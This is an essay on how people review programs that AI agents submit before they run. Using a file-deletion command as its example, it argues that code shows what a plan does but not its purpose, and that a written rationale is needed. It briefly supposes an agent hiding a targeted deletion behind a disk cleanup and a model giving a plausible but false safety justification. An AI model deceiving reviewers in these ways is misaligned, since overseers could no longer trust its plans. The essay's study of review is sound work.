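# What Code Leaves Unsaid: Purpose, Rationale and the Review of AI Plans Written as Programs

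## What a script fixes and what it leaves unsaid

A code plan is a program or script that an AI system submits for review, before anyone runs it, to show what it proposes to do. The proposer is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a shell or a database, and it writes the script. The reviewer, a person or another program, reads the script and approves or rejects it. The executor runs exactly what the reviewer approved. Eric Drexler's open agency model divides AI work in a similar way, and companies use a similar division when one engineer writes a database change and another approves it.

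Reviewers now have more such scripts to read, because agents have begun to act by writing whole programs. In the older arrangement, an agent picked a tool, called it, read the result and picked the next one, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for finding and calling outside tools. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement, which Anthropic and Cloudflare have both deployed. The agent looks up the tools it needs for a user's query and writes a single self-contained program that includes all the tool calls, control flow and data transformations. A separate environment runs the program and returns only the final result to the model. In the paper's example, an agent computes summary statistics from a CSV file of several gigabytes by writing one Python script that loads the file, filters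 the rows, calculates the statistics and formats the output. This method uses fewer tokens and takes less time than a long exchange of single calls.

A reviewer can read the whole plan before anything happens, in a language with an exact meaning. But the workflow that Felendler and colleagues set out goes straight from writing the code to running it, so an operator who wants an approval step has to add one. Their defences against attack do include a check on the code before execution. The agent also rewrites its program when a run fails, so the script that finally succeeds may not be the one the reviewer saw.

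### One command, part by part

Suppose an agent looks after a file server. The server's volume holds 10 TB, and 9.1 TB of it is full. The agent proposes this:

```
find /srv/exports -type f -atime +90 -delete
```

`find` is a standard Unix program that walks through a directory tree and evaluates an expression on every file. According to *FIND(1)*, the manual page for the GNU version common on Linux, `find` evaluates the expression from left to right, treats neighbouring parts as joined by a logical "and", and moves on to the next file as soon as one part is false.

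- `/srv/exports` is the starting point. `find` descends into every directory below it, including any other disk that someone has mounted there, because the command lacks the `-xdev` option that would keep it on one device.
- `-type f` is true of regular files only. Directories and symbolic links fail the test and stay, even a directory that the run has just emptied.
- `-atime +90` is true of a file whose last access lies more than 90 days back. `find` counts in whole periods of 24 hours and drops the fraction, so the file must have gone unopened for at least 91 days.
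- `-delete` removes each file that has passed both tests. It asks for no confirmation. Its place at the end matters: with `-delete` in front, the manual warns, `find` would try to delete everything below the starting point.

People often get the `+90` wrong. In the bug tracker of the Austin Group, which maintains the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, a commenter objects to a sentence that explains `-atime +7` as seven or more days. The option means eight or more days, and the commenter calls this "a classic mistake".

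On this server the command would delete 12,400 files totaling 1.7 TB and leave 7.4 TB in use, or 74% of the volume. The script contains none of these figures. It fixes a rule, and which files match that rule depends on the state of the disk when the script runs. A reviewer can list the matching files in advance with a trial run that uses `-print` in place of `-delete`, as GNU suggests, but the list may change if somebody opens one of the files before the real run.

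The behaviour of a script is the operations it performs when run and their direct effects. Given the state of the disk, this script completely determines its behaviour. The great merit of a plan in code is that nobody has to ask the agent what will happen.

### Two purposes that fit it

A plan's purpose is the state of the world it is meant to bring about. At least two purposes fit the command.

Purpose A is to bring disk use under 80%, which means under 8 TB on a 10 TB volume. To do this, the agent has to free a little over 1.1 TB, and the command frees 1.7 TB.

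Purpose B is to hold no personal data more than 90 days after it was created. The exports might be customer records that departments have pulled from a database, and the company might have promised its customers this limit. The files would have to be deleted even if the volume were nearly empty.

A file created 200 days ago but opened last week fails the `-atime` test, which checks last access, so the command does not delete it. Under purpose A this is harmless, even desirable, because somebody evidently still uses the file and the command frees enough space without deleting it. Under purpose B, keeping the file is a breach because it is 110 days past the limit.

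The two purposes differ even more over archive copies. If the company only wants its disk space back (purpose A), the data are still worth keeping and must be copied to other storage before the original is deleted. If the company wants to stop holding the data (purpose B), keeping that copy would defeat the purpose. The command makes no copy, which is correct under B. Under A, either an archive already exists or the plan is missing a step. A reviewer can't tell from the command which purpose the company has.

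The script tests access time rather than creation time, which makes purpose B somewhat less likely but does not rule it out. Some file systems do not record a creation time (the "birth time", in Unix terms), and according to the GNU manual, `find` cannot test it on every system. An agent that found no birth times might well have used `-atime` as the nearest available substitute. An agent with purpose B might also have chosen `-atime` carelessly.

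### The timestamp under the test

Both readings so far take for granted that the server knows when someone last opened a file. It may not.

The `-atime` test reads a timestamp that the file system keeps of each file's last access. Red Hat's *Relatime Drive Access Optimization* explains that POSIX requires this record, and that updating it causes constant disk writes, even when the file is read from the memory cache. Few programs use the information. Red Hat's *Configuring atime Updates* therefore suggests that administrators may prefer to reduce the updates or switch them off. Mounting the volume with the `noatime` option stops Linux from writing access times. If a file is created after that, its access timestamp will normally stay at the time of creation. After three months, a report that the sales team opens every morning will look as if nobody has opened it since it was created.

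LWN, a news site about Linux development, points out that wrong access times can cause problems for some backup tools and for `tmpwatch`, a utility that deletes unused files. The agent's command is roughly a one-line version of `tmpwatch`. A trial run with `-print` would not catch the problem, because it would read the same stale timestamps and print the same wrong list.

Linux normally uses a milder default called `relatime`. It has done so since kernel version 2.6.30, released in 2009, according to the mount command's manual, quoted in *Improve Linux system performance with noatime*. Under `relatime`, an access updates the timestamp only if the old value is earlier than the file's last change or more than a day old. The record can therefore lag by about a day, which hardly matters to a test that waits 91 days. The assumption will probably hold on an ordinary installation, but it is less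 safe on a large, busy volume, where an administrator has a reason to reduce writes. Anyone with access to the server can look up the mount options in a few seconds, but they are part of the server's configuration and appear nowhere in the script.

The effect of `noatime` also depends on the purpose. Under purpose B, the option would help. The file from 200 days ago would keep its old timestamp despite last week's access, so the command would delete it, as the 90-day limit requires. Under purpose A, disk use would still drop below 80%, but people would lose files they had been using that morning. The operator evidently also wanted people to keep the files they work with, but nobody had thought to write that down.

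### World, specification, requirement

In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a vocabulary for control software that also fits this situation closely. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) separate the machine, which is the computer with its software, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people feel the machine's effects. In *The World and the Machine*, Jackson (1995) argues that developers have to balance their attention between the two, and that failing to do so has helped to create the gulf between researchers and practitioners. Zave, looking back on their joint work, goes further and calls the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

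Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. This is a requirement, a condition on the environment, and the software cannot act on it directly because it receives no signal when a person enters. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock. A specification describes the machine's behaviour at its boundary with the environment. It may mention only events that the two share, constrain only events that the machine controls, and state its conditions only in terms of what has already happened.

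To get from the requirement to a specification, Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, so entries can never outnumber pushes. Nobody can push while the barrier is locked, as long as the lock and unlock signals alternate. The software therefore only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins, which it can do by locking the barrier in time. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the specification gives the software less than 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. A programmer who saw only the 760-millisecond limit would not know where it came from.

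The three kinds of statement stand in one relation:

```
W, S ⊢ R
```

W holds the facts about the world, S the specification and R the requirement. (Jackson and Zave write E, for environment, in place of W.) The symbol ⊢ means "entail", so R must be true wherever W and S are both true. W is in the indicative mood because it describes how things are whatever the machine does, while S and R are in the optative mood because they describe how somebody would like things to be. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on a later paper by Zave and Jackson, calls the members of W "domain knowledge" or "domain assumptions". "Domain assumptions" suits a code plan better, since the planner may be wrong about them. An assumption is something that must be true of the world for the behaviour to achieve the purpose.

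R corresponds to the purpose, W to the assumptions and S to the behaviour. Strictly, a script is a program that implements a specification, but for a single `find` command the difference between the two is too small to matter.

The scheme also explains why code is a poor guide to purpose. Jackson and Zave derive a specification by removing from the requirement everything that the machine cannot reach. Jackson (1997) writes in *The meaning of requirements* that the result is enough for an implementer to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". That suits an implementer or an executor, but a reviewer needs to know about the environment, because that is where the plan will do good or harm. The derivation has removed most of that information from the text.

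### Why S does not settle W or R

The deletion command is the same, character for character, under both purposes, but W has to contain different facts for each. Under purpose A, W must contain at least three: the matching files are on the full volume, deleting them frees their space, and an archive copy of each exists elsewhere. Given these facts, S brings disk use down to 74% and loses nothing that anyone wants. Under purpose B, W must contain the facts that nobody opens a file again after creating it, that no copy exists elsewhere, and that something runs the command again every day, since more files pass the limit each night. Given these facts, S keeps the company within its 90 days, give or take a day or so from rounding. The two sets of assumptions contradict each other on whether copies exist.

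A command's failure to achieve a purpose is weak evidence that the planner did not have that purpose. Somebody opened an old file last week, so one set of assumptions is false and the command does not achieve purpose B. This shows that the agent had purpose A in mind only if the agent knew about the file. An agent that wanted B, and wrongly believed that nobody reopens old exports, would have written the same line.

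Knowing W for certain would not be enough either. W and S together entail, among other things, that disk use falls below 80%, that it falls below 85%, that 12,400 files cease to exist, and that anyone who needs one of them on Monday won't have it. The logic doesn't show which of these results somebody wanted. The planner might have accepted the loss of the files to free up space, or it might have wanted a particular file gone and used the free space as cover.

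Purposes also come in layers. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile requirement is about a turnstile, about admitting and excluding visitors, or about the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, a developer might properly recommend free entry, or selling the zoo for its land. Their solution is to write down at the start which events and things in the world the requirement concerns, with a careful description of how to recognise each. The disk example has similar layers. Somebody may want use under 80% to stop an alarm, to leave enough room for tonight's exports, or to let the company put off buying storage until next year. Adding a disk would help the exports as much as deleting files would, but it would not help the company delay buying storage.

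### A specification is still not an intention

The agent submitted bare code, and a formal statement of what the code must achieve might be all that was missing. Lahiri (2026) argues for such statements in *Intent Formalization*. He calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping the repeated number altogether. The English request allows both results, but a postcondition, a checkable statement of what must be true after the code has run, allows only one.

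The deletion command can also have a postcondition: after the run, no regular file under `/srv/exports` has a last access 91 or more days back. But a command that deleted every file in the directory would also satisfy it. Lahiri reports the same kind of gap in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty result passed. The deletion postcondition likewise needs one more clause, requiring that every file not due for deletion is still there.

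With that clause added, the postcondition determines which files go and which stay. It is a behavioural specification, a statement of what must be true of the program, and a tool could check it. But it is equally true under purpose A and purpose B. The file from 200 days ago is still there, as specified, and the specification does not settle whether that is a success or a breach. More detail about the files would not help, because the command does the same thing to them under either purpose. A specification can include the purpose itself, for instance that the directory holds no personal data more than 90 days old, but then somebody has to supply that purpose. Lahiri acknowledges this when he writes that a specification has no oracle except the user, meaning that only the user can judge whether it is the right one.

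So someone has to state the purpose in words. The rationale is the prose that accompanies the code plan and gives the plan's purpose, assumptions and expected consequences, along with the alternatives the planner rejected. An expected consequence is an observable result that the planner predicts, such as a reading of 74% after the run, which anyone can later compare with what happened.

A rationale can fail in several ways that are easily confused. It is accurate if it describes the script's behaviour, with no undeclared actions (operations that nothing in the prose mentions or supports) and no unfulfilled claims (statements about the script that no operation carries out). The plan is adequate if its behaviour, given true assumptions, achieves the stated purpose; showing that W and S entail R for a real plan is substantial work. The rationale is sincere if the stated purpose is what actually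 led the planner to produce the script. For example, an agent might write that its command deletes every export that nobody has opened for 91 days, in order to comply with the 90-day limit on personal data. If the server records access times and people reopen old files, the rationale is accurate and may be sincere, but the plan is inadequate because reopening an export can keep it past the limit.

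## How much of the purpose can be read from the code

A reviewer who sees only the deletion command will start guessing its purpose before finishing the line. Most people would guess that a disk is full (purpose A), but the command also fits the 90-day limit on personal data (purpose B). The script and its context offer clues, but any of them can mislead.

### The clues and how they mislead

Readers usually start with the names. Changing one letter of `/srv/exports` would make the command search a different directory, so that name is a reliable guide to where the files are, but a poorer guide to what they are. "Exports" could mean records exported from a database, but Unix administrators also use the word for directories that a server shares over the network, which could hold anything. Other names are free choices. The agent could save the command as `free_space.sh` or as `purge_customer_data.sh`,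 and it would delete the same files. Such a name is a very short rationale, and it can be wrong in all the ways a long one can. Often it is out of date because somebody copied a script for a new job and kept the old file name.

The structure of the script is harder to fake, but it is still hard to interpret. The command selects files by last access, which suits purpose A, since people will miss unused files least. But it never measures how full the disk is and has no target at which to stop, which suits purpose B. Both features also have mundane explanations. The agent may have used `-atime` because creation times were missing, and it may have left out a stopping point because it had already worked out that the rule frees enough space. A reader who treats every feature as a deliberate choice will read purpose into details that were only convenient to write.

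Tests can settle more. Suppose a test sets up an old file with a recent access time, runs the command, and checks that the file is still there. Purpose B would normally require removing that file, so whoever wrote the test either had another purpose in mind or made a mistake. But most tests of this command would use files that nobody has opened since creating them, and both purposes require the same result for those files. An agent that writes its tests after its script may also only record what the script already does. People write tests for other reasons too. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) reports that 54% of surveyed Microsoft developers agreed that isolating dependencies between teams is an important benefit of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

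The history of the code can also give clues to its purpose. A version-control system keeps each change with its date, author and a message, which may mention the request behind the change. The Microsoft developers spent on average 16% of their code-reading time on such messages and comparisons between versions, although several of those interviewed complained that their teammates' messages lacked detail. A script that an agent wrote a minute ago has no history, but the server does. Perhaps a disk alarm went off last night, or the company's privacy officer sent a reminder. Such events are often better clues than anything in the script, but they can be coincidences. A volume that is 91% full will set off alarms whatever the reason for today's deletion.

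An experienced reviewer also knows that administrators commonly delete temporary files by access time, so the command looks like routine cleanup. This convention is good evidence of why people typically write such a command, but much weaker evidence of the purpose here, because a language model wrote it. The model has learned from many scripts that other people wrote for their own reasons, and it may well produce the usual command for deleting old files regardless of why its user wants them deleted.

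### The odds on a guess

Bayes' rule shows how much such clues are worth together. Write *s* for the script:

```
P(A | s)     P(s | A)     P(A)
--------  =  --------  ×  ----
P(B | s)     P(s | B)     P(B)
```

The left side is the odds of purpose A against purpose B after the reviewer has read the script, and the last fraction is the odds before. The middle fraction compares how often an agent with each purpose would write exactly this script.

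Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents with purpose A write this line 8% of the time and agents with purpose B write it 2% of the time. Reading the line then multiplies the odds of A over B by four. If the two purposes were equally common on this server, the reviewer should now be 80% confident of A. If B was four times as common because the company is in the middle of a privacy clean-up, the odds are now even.

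In the 80% case, a reviewer who always guesses A is wrong one time in five. More skill won't lower that error rate, because the fifth script is character-for-character identical to the other four. The same is true for a language model. A more capable model may estimate the factor of four more accurately, but to tell identical scripts apart it needs other information, such as the user's request or the server's settings. A test in which models guess the purposes of scripts would therefore partly measure how typical those purposes are.

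An average of four in five also overstates how reliable the reviewer is. Approval steps exist largely to catch unusual plans, and guesses based on what people usually mean are least accurate for those plans.

### The man at the pump

The same trouble arises with people, and philosophers have studied it closely. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house are the leaders of a great state who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes that better men will take power once these leaders are dead. University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints her description of what else is happening. The man's arm goes up and down, and certain muscles contract. The arm casts a shadow on a rockery, which looks like a face from one position. The pump clicks out a noticeable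 rhythm. Anscombe asks what this man is doing.

All these descriptions are true of a single series of movements, and we can sort them by asking "why?" Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the start of the exchange, in which the man is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the house supply. If he has joined the plot, he can add that he is replenishing the supply to poison the inhabitants. If asked why he is making a face on the rockery, he will probably say that he didn't know he was. In Anscombe's terms, that answer refuses the question, so the description of the shadow drops out of the series. Each remaining description gives the intention behind the one before it, and the last gives the intention behind them all. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* stresses that the man moves his arm *because*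 he is operating the pump, which is a stronger claim than that he does both.

The deletion command belongs to two such series:

- Under purpose A, the agent runs `find` to delete 12,400 files, to free 1.7 TB, to bring disk use under 80%.
- Under purpose B, the agent runs `find` to delete 12,400 files, to remove personal data that has passed its limit, to keep the company's promise to its customers.

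The two series share their first two steps and then differ. Deleting the files also frees disk space under purpose B, but only as a by-product, like the clicking of the pump. The script supplies only the start of each series, and the rest depends on circumstances outside the script. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, notes that in the right situation, typing at a keyboard also counts as preparing a handout for class. Likewise, deleting files counts as keeping a promise only if somebody made the promise.

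Even so, some of the purpose can be read from the code. Anscombe opposes the idea that an intention is purely inner. She thinks the first place to look for it is what the person actually does. As Speaks explains, a bystander who describes what somebody is doing will usually list that person's intentional actions, and will usually be right without any special inquiry. In the same way, any competent reader of the command can see that the agent means to delete old, unused files. The purposes a step or two beyond that are harder to read from the code.

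Another of her examples shows a danger in guessing at all. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the man's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in the shopping, and altering the list would not correct it. If the detective's notes differ from what the man bought, the notes are wrong.

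If a reviewer infers the purpose from the script, that purpose will fit the script, so it can't help the reviewer find a fault in it. For example, a reviewer who sees `-atime` and concludes that the agent wants to remove unused files will then find that the command is well suited to removing unused files. If the company had asked for the removal of *old* files, the reviewer would miss the error. To catch it, the reviewer needs to learn the purpose from somewhere other than the code.

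### Self-explanatory code

Many programmers would reply that the command is badly written. In their view, good code has names that explain what each part is for, describes the intended result rather than the steps, and comes with tests that show what counts as success. A separate explanation would then be one more text to maintain, and it would soon be wrong. How developers work gives this view some support. The developers LaToza and colleagues studied went to the code first when they wanted to understand it, and spent 42% of their code-reading time on the source and another 20% in the debugger. They had little faith in design documents, which were hard to find and might no longer match the program.

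The deletion script can certainly have better names:

```
RETENTION_DAYS=90
delete_expired_personal_data() {
  find /srv/exports -type f -atime +"$RETENTION_DAYS" -delete
}
delete_expired_personal_data
```

A reader now knows that the agent claims purpose B, and may notice that `-atime` is an odd way to measure the age of personal data. That mismatch was undetectable before. But if the agent renames `RETENTION_DAYS` to `UNUSED_DAYS` and the function to `free_disk_space`, the names will indicate purpose A and the script will delete exactly the same files, because the names don't affect what the shell does. The purpose is explained only by a few English words in the program, and a reviewer has as much reason to check them as any other prose.

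A more ambitious rewrite puts the purpose into the behaviour:

```
percent_used() {
  df --output=pcent /srv/exports | tail -n 1 | tr -dc '0-9'
}
[ "$(percent_used)" -ge 80 ] || exit 0
find /srv/exports -type f -atime +90 -delete
[ "$(percent_used)" -lt 80 ]
```

`df` reports how full the volume is. The script stops without deleting anything if use is already below 80%, and it reports failure if use is still 80% or more at the end. The purpose would still show if `percent_used` had a meaningless name, since nobody who wanted purpose B would skip the deletion because the disk had room.

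The view holds quite well where a machine can measure the purpose, as with disk use, which is a single number that a script can read. Yet even the longer script leaves out whether archive copies exist and why the limit is 80%. Purpose B is harder to express in code, because no command like `df` reports whether a file contains personal data or what the company promised about it. Declarative code has the same limitation. A storage rule that reads "expire after 90 days" describes the wanted result, but it doesn't show whether the company adopted it to save money or to protect its customers.

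### What developers fail to find in code

This difficulty is familiar even to people who read code all day. LaToza and colleagues asked Microsoft developers to rate nineteen possible problems, and analysed the answers of 104 software engineers. "Understanding the rationale behind a piece of code" ranked highest, with 66% agreeing that it was a serious problem for them. In response to more detailed questions, 82% said it takes a lot of effort to understand why code works the way it does, 73% said the same of whether somebody wrote it as a temporary workaround, and 62% of "what it's trying to accomplish". The immediate aim thus seems somewhat easier to recover than the reasons for the method, though most respondents found both hard.

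Only 17% of developers had serious trouble with code they had written themselves a while ago, against 56% for other people's code. This fits the interviews, in which developers could discuss their product's architecture and history in detail without looking anything up. Almost none of this knowledge was written down. One developer said, "Lots of design information is kept in peoples' heads". When developers couldn't answer a question from the code, they would walk down the corridor and ask a colleague. They hardly ever wrote the answer down, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Adding a comment meant going through the whole procedure for changing code, and some developers felt that what they had just learned was not authoritative enough to record under their own names.

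In a later survey, *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers used one open question to ask developers at the same company what hard-to-answer questions about code they had recently asked. The 179 respondents supplied 371 questions, which the researchers grouped into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. Rationale was the largest category, with 42 reports, followed by "intent and implementation" with 32; debugging had 26. The two largest categories make up about a fifth of the total.

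Among the rationale questions, fourteen reports concerned why somebody had done something this way, and fifteen concerned why they had *not* done it some other way. Code is particularly unlikely to answer the second question, because it contains only the chosen option. The deletion command, for example, doesn't show whether the agent considered moving the files to cheaper storage. Nine reports concerned whether something was intentional, accidental or a hack, and the same doubt applies to `-atime`. Another five, in a category on contracts between pieces of code, concerned what assumptions the code makes about the conditions it will run under.

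LaToza and Myers warn that these counts of reports do not measure how often a question comes up, that people report what they happen to remember, and that everyone in the sample worked for one organisation. No single question dominated. The respondents also worked on large commercial products, where the reason for a line may be a decision another team made years earlier. A reviewer of a short script has much less to reconstruct but, unlike those developers, has no colleague nearby who remembers the reason.

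### Can anyone write the rest down?

Documentation cannot fully make up for purpose missing from the code if, as Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building*, the most important part of what programmers know cannot be written down. He holds that the real product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means knowing how to do certain things and also being able to explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

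In his account, a programmer who has the theory can do three things that go beyond the documents. She can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, which for the deletion command means knowing whose files these are and where the figure of 90 comes from. She can justify each part, such as the choice of `-atime` over some other test. She can also respond well to requests for changes. If the finance department asks to keep its files for a year, she will know whether one exception is enough or the whole rule was a mistake.

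His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. A second group wanted to extend one group's good compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases they proposed additions that did not use facilities the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed these at length. The additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The first group saw the problems at once and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

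Naur attributes the failure to the kind of knowledge needed to modify a program well. The programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and Naur thinks such resemblances can't be reduced to rules, just as those between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines can't. He concludes that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". If he is right, a written rationale can't convey the theory either.

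The computer scientist Donald Knuth accepted most of this but rejected the conclusion. Miller quotes him in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* calling the conclusion an "unproved assertion" and saying that better methods of documentation can communicate everything necessary to maintain and modify a program. Miller disagrees, relying on Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A person could know every true proposition about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Having a theory likewise includes being able to use it, and a document cannot contain that ability.

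That last point is true, but it doesn't answer Knuth, because the dispute is over whether a reader can acquire a skill with a manual's help. The compiler story doesn't settle this in Naur's favour, since it describes only one group of readers for whom one set of documents was not enough. Naur also softens his claim that revival is impossible, going straight on to describe it as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. The story itself partly counts against him, because the compiler's original developers corrected the second group in words, and could have written down each piece of advice once they knew the question. But they could not have written answers in advance to every question that anyone might raise.

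Part of his argument still holds. The second group already had a written account of the facilities they overlooked but failed to see that it applied to their problem, so it is not clear that more documentation would have helped.

A reviewer of a code plan needs far less than those programmers did, because deciding whether one script should run is a smaller job than extending a compiler or looking after the 200,000-line monitoring system in Naur's second case. The sentence "this run is to bring disk use under 80%" is a plain proposition that she can understand without special skill, and it supplies the purpose missing from the command. It won't help her judge whether the same rule would suit next quarter's exports, so she will have to ask somebody. With an agent's script, that may mean asking both the agent and the user, because the user knows what the job is for but may never have looked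 at the code.

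## Deciding whether a code plan needs a written rationale

Asking about the purpose of every script would take up much of a reviewer's day. An organisation could instead require the agent to send a written rationale with each code plan, which it can produce in seconds. But the reviewer then has to read and compare two texts, and may trust whichever is easier to follow. Researchers disagree about whether the rationale is worth having, and the experiments so far give some support to both sides.

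### The argument for writing reasons down

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students building a software product for an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey went through it with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

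She thinks of a software system as having three layers: the goals and constraints it has to meet, the code, and the developers' shared understanding of the code. Problems in each layer build up like a debt. Technical debt is messy code that makes later changes harder. Cognitive debt is a team's gradual loss of understanding. Intent debt is a lack of the written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems need to work on the code safely.

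Programmers can usually tidy messy code later, but in Storey's view the reasons for a decision are difficult and sometimes impossible to recover, so people should record them at the time. She adds that source code used to carry some of its author's intent in its names and design, and that this may no longer happen when an AI system writes the code. The user who asked for the deletion command can explain its purpose in one sentence today, but may have left the company in a year.

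Her evidence comes mostly from teams that maintain a product for months or years. A script that is run once and discarded can't accumulate much debt of this kind. Its effects can outlast it, though, because the 12,400 files will stay missing after people have forgotten the command.

Storey also warns against letting AI write the documentation as well as the code, because this "substitutes the appearance of understanding for the real thing". The same objection applies to a rationale written by an agent. But she is mainly worried about explanations of what a system does, which teams might accept instead of learning how it works. The objection applies less to a statement of purpose if the agent takes it from the user's request instead of inventing one to suit the script.

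Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider a different reader, a user who can't read code. They compare an AI coding system to a compiler, since both translate a person's writing into a more exact language. Programmers test compiled programs before relying on them, and Xu and colleagues think AI-written programs need human supervision too, at least in critical cases. A model can answer the same request with different programs, and it may have picked up biases from its training data. They conclude that such a system should deliver a justification with every program.

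They require the justification to have two properties. *Cognitive alignment* means that it is in natural language and follows the way people reason, so that a non-expert can judge it without inspecting the code. *Semantic faithfulness* means that it reflects how the system actually arrived at the program, and that a machine can check it against the program.

Their example is a server that lets users upload a profile picture and should accept only `.png` files. The program checks the file's name but saves the file even when the check fails. A model may describe the program as safe because it contains an `if` statement, and a layperson could easily follow that justification even though it is false.

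Semantic faithfulness combines accuracy with sincerity. A tool that compares the justification with the code can test only its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also explain why existing tools are inadequate. Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, spot known faulty patterns well but can hardly express what a program is for. Formal verification can prove more, but an expert has to write the specification and construct the proof. Tools that compare comments with code mostly check small technical points, such as whether a value can be missing. The researchers suggest training models to write better justifications. A model would earn a reward only if its justification discussed the `.png` rule, for instance, and it would have to justify two programs in the same way if they behaved the same. Xu and colleagues report no experiment, so we don't yet know whether this would work.

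### The argument for spending the effort elsewhere

A mistake in a command may make it fail or do damage that somebody notices, but a false sentence in a rationale can remain indefinitely without causing an error, because computers don't execute prose. Prose also goes out of date when somebody changes the code and forgets to update the explanation. A reader who believes a false explanation is worse off than one who had none and had to read the code. Programmers who favour self-explanatory code would therefore put the effort into names and tests, while Lahiri would put it into specifications that a machine can check.

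An outdated rationale is less of a worry when a plan runs only once, because the agent writes the script and the rationale within the same minute, and the reviewer may read both that afternoon. It is more of a worry if the script will run every night for years, or if the agent rewrites the script after a failed run without updating the rationale.

The point about execution is correct, but a person still has to supply the purpose written into a specification, as Lahiri accepts. Other parts of a rationale, such as the predicted disk use, are easy to test.

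Storey treats prose and checkable statements as compatible. Her list of ways to record intent includes tests that capture a purpose, so that a failing test can show that the system has drifted from it. The disagreement is about whether checkable statements are enough on their own. That depends partly on how well people can judge them, which has now been measured.

### Experiments with design rationale

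Engineers use the term "design rationale" for a record of why designers made a decision, which alternatives they considered and what they traded off. According to *Design rationale* (2008), after more than thirty years of research it was still uncertain whether such records were worth producing, and many, if not most, of the research projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, ran one of the few controlled experiments. Fifty master's students in Rome acted as designers on a hospital software project whose original designers had moved away. The requirements had since changed, and each student had to reconsider two earlier decisions. The student's papers gave only the outcome for one decision, but included the rationale as well for the other. The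 students worked both alone and in teams of five.

The rationale took the form of scores. For each decision, the documents recorded how important each goal was and how well each alternative met it. The benefit of an alternative is the sum of the products:

```
benefit(alternative) = Σ  importance(goal) × fulfilment(alternative, goal)
                      goals
```

Suppose, with invented scores out of five, that the company gives freeing disk space an importance of 5, keeping old files an importance of 1 and low cost an importance of 3. Deleting the old exports scores 5, 0 and 5 on these goals, for a weighted total of 25 + 0 + 15 = 40. Moving them to cheaper storage scores 5, 5 and 2, for a total of 25 + 5 + 6 = 36, so the agent proposes deletion. Then a lawsuit makes old files valuable, and the importance of keeping them rises from 1 to 4. Moving the files now totals 51, while deletion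 still totals 40. Somebody who has the scores can see that the plan is now wrong by changing one number. With only the command, they would first have to find out that anyone had considered moving the files.

The students made significantly more correct decisions when they had the rationale, both individually and in teams, and the time they needed did not change significantly. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers were testing their own technique, and the students could assume that the documents gave the real reasons, which a reviewer of an agent's plan can't assume.

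Falessi and colleagues also describe an earlier controlled experiment by Bratthall and colleagues, in which 17 participants had to predict what changes to two software systems would affect. Those who had a design rationale were faster and more often right, but only part of the improvement was statistically significant, and the results for one of the systems were inconclusive.

Karsenty's study of 1996 looked at what designers ask when they reuse somebody else's design. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that the rationale documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including questions about the reasons for decisions and about other possible choices. The documents did not answer the remaining 59%, many of which seem to have been about the design itself, such as how it carried out its functions. (Accounts of the study differ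 on its subject. Sutcliffe and Ryan place it in mechanical engineering, while Falessi and colleagues describe a software project nine months old.)

A reviewer of a code plan also has the script, so the 41% is less disappointing than it may look. She can find out from the code how the command selects files, so the rationale only has to answer the kind of question that Karsenty's documents did answer.

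Human designers have rarely kept such records, and Sutcliffe and Ryan's experience helps explain why. They taught about a dozen software designers a simple notation for questions, options and criteria, then gave them fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of the discussion on the notation, more than on anything else. Eight months later, none had used it again. Most of those who replied said they hadn't had the opportunity, and the company's managers hadn't pushed for it, but the designers also thought it took too much time for what it gave them.

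An agent, however, will fill in any notation for any script, as often as asked. This removes the main practical objection to design rationale but also makes the rationale less informative. A busy engineer who writes down a reason probably has one, whereas an agent can write a fluent reason for a command it copied from a common pattern without considering any alternative.

### When explanations mislead people

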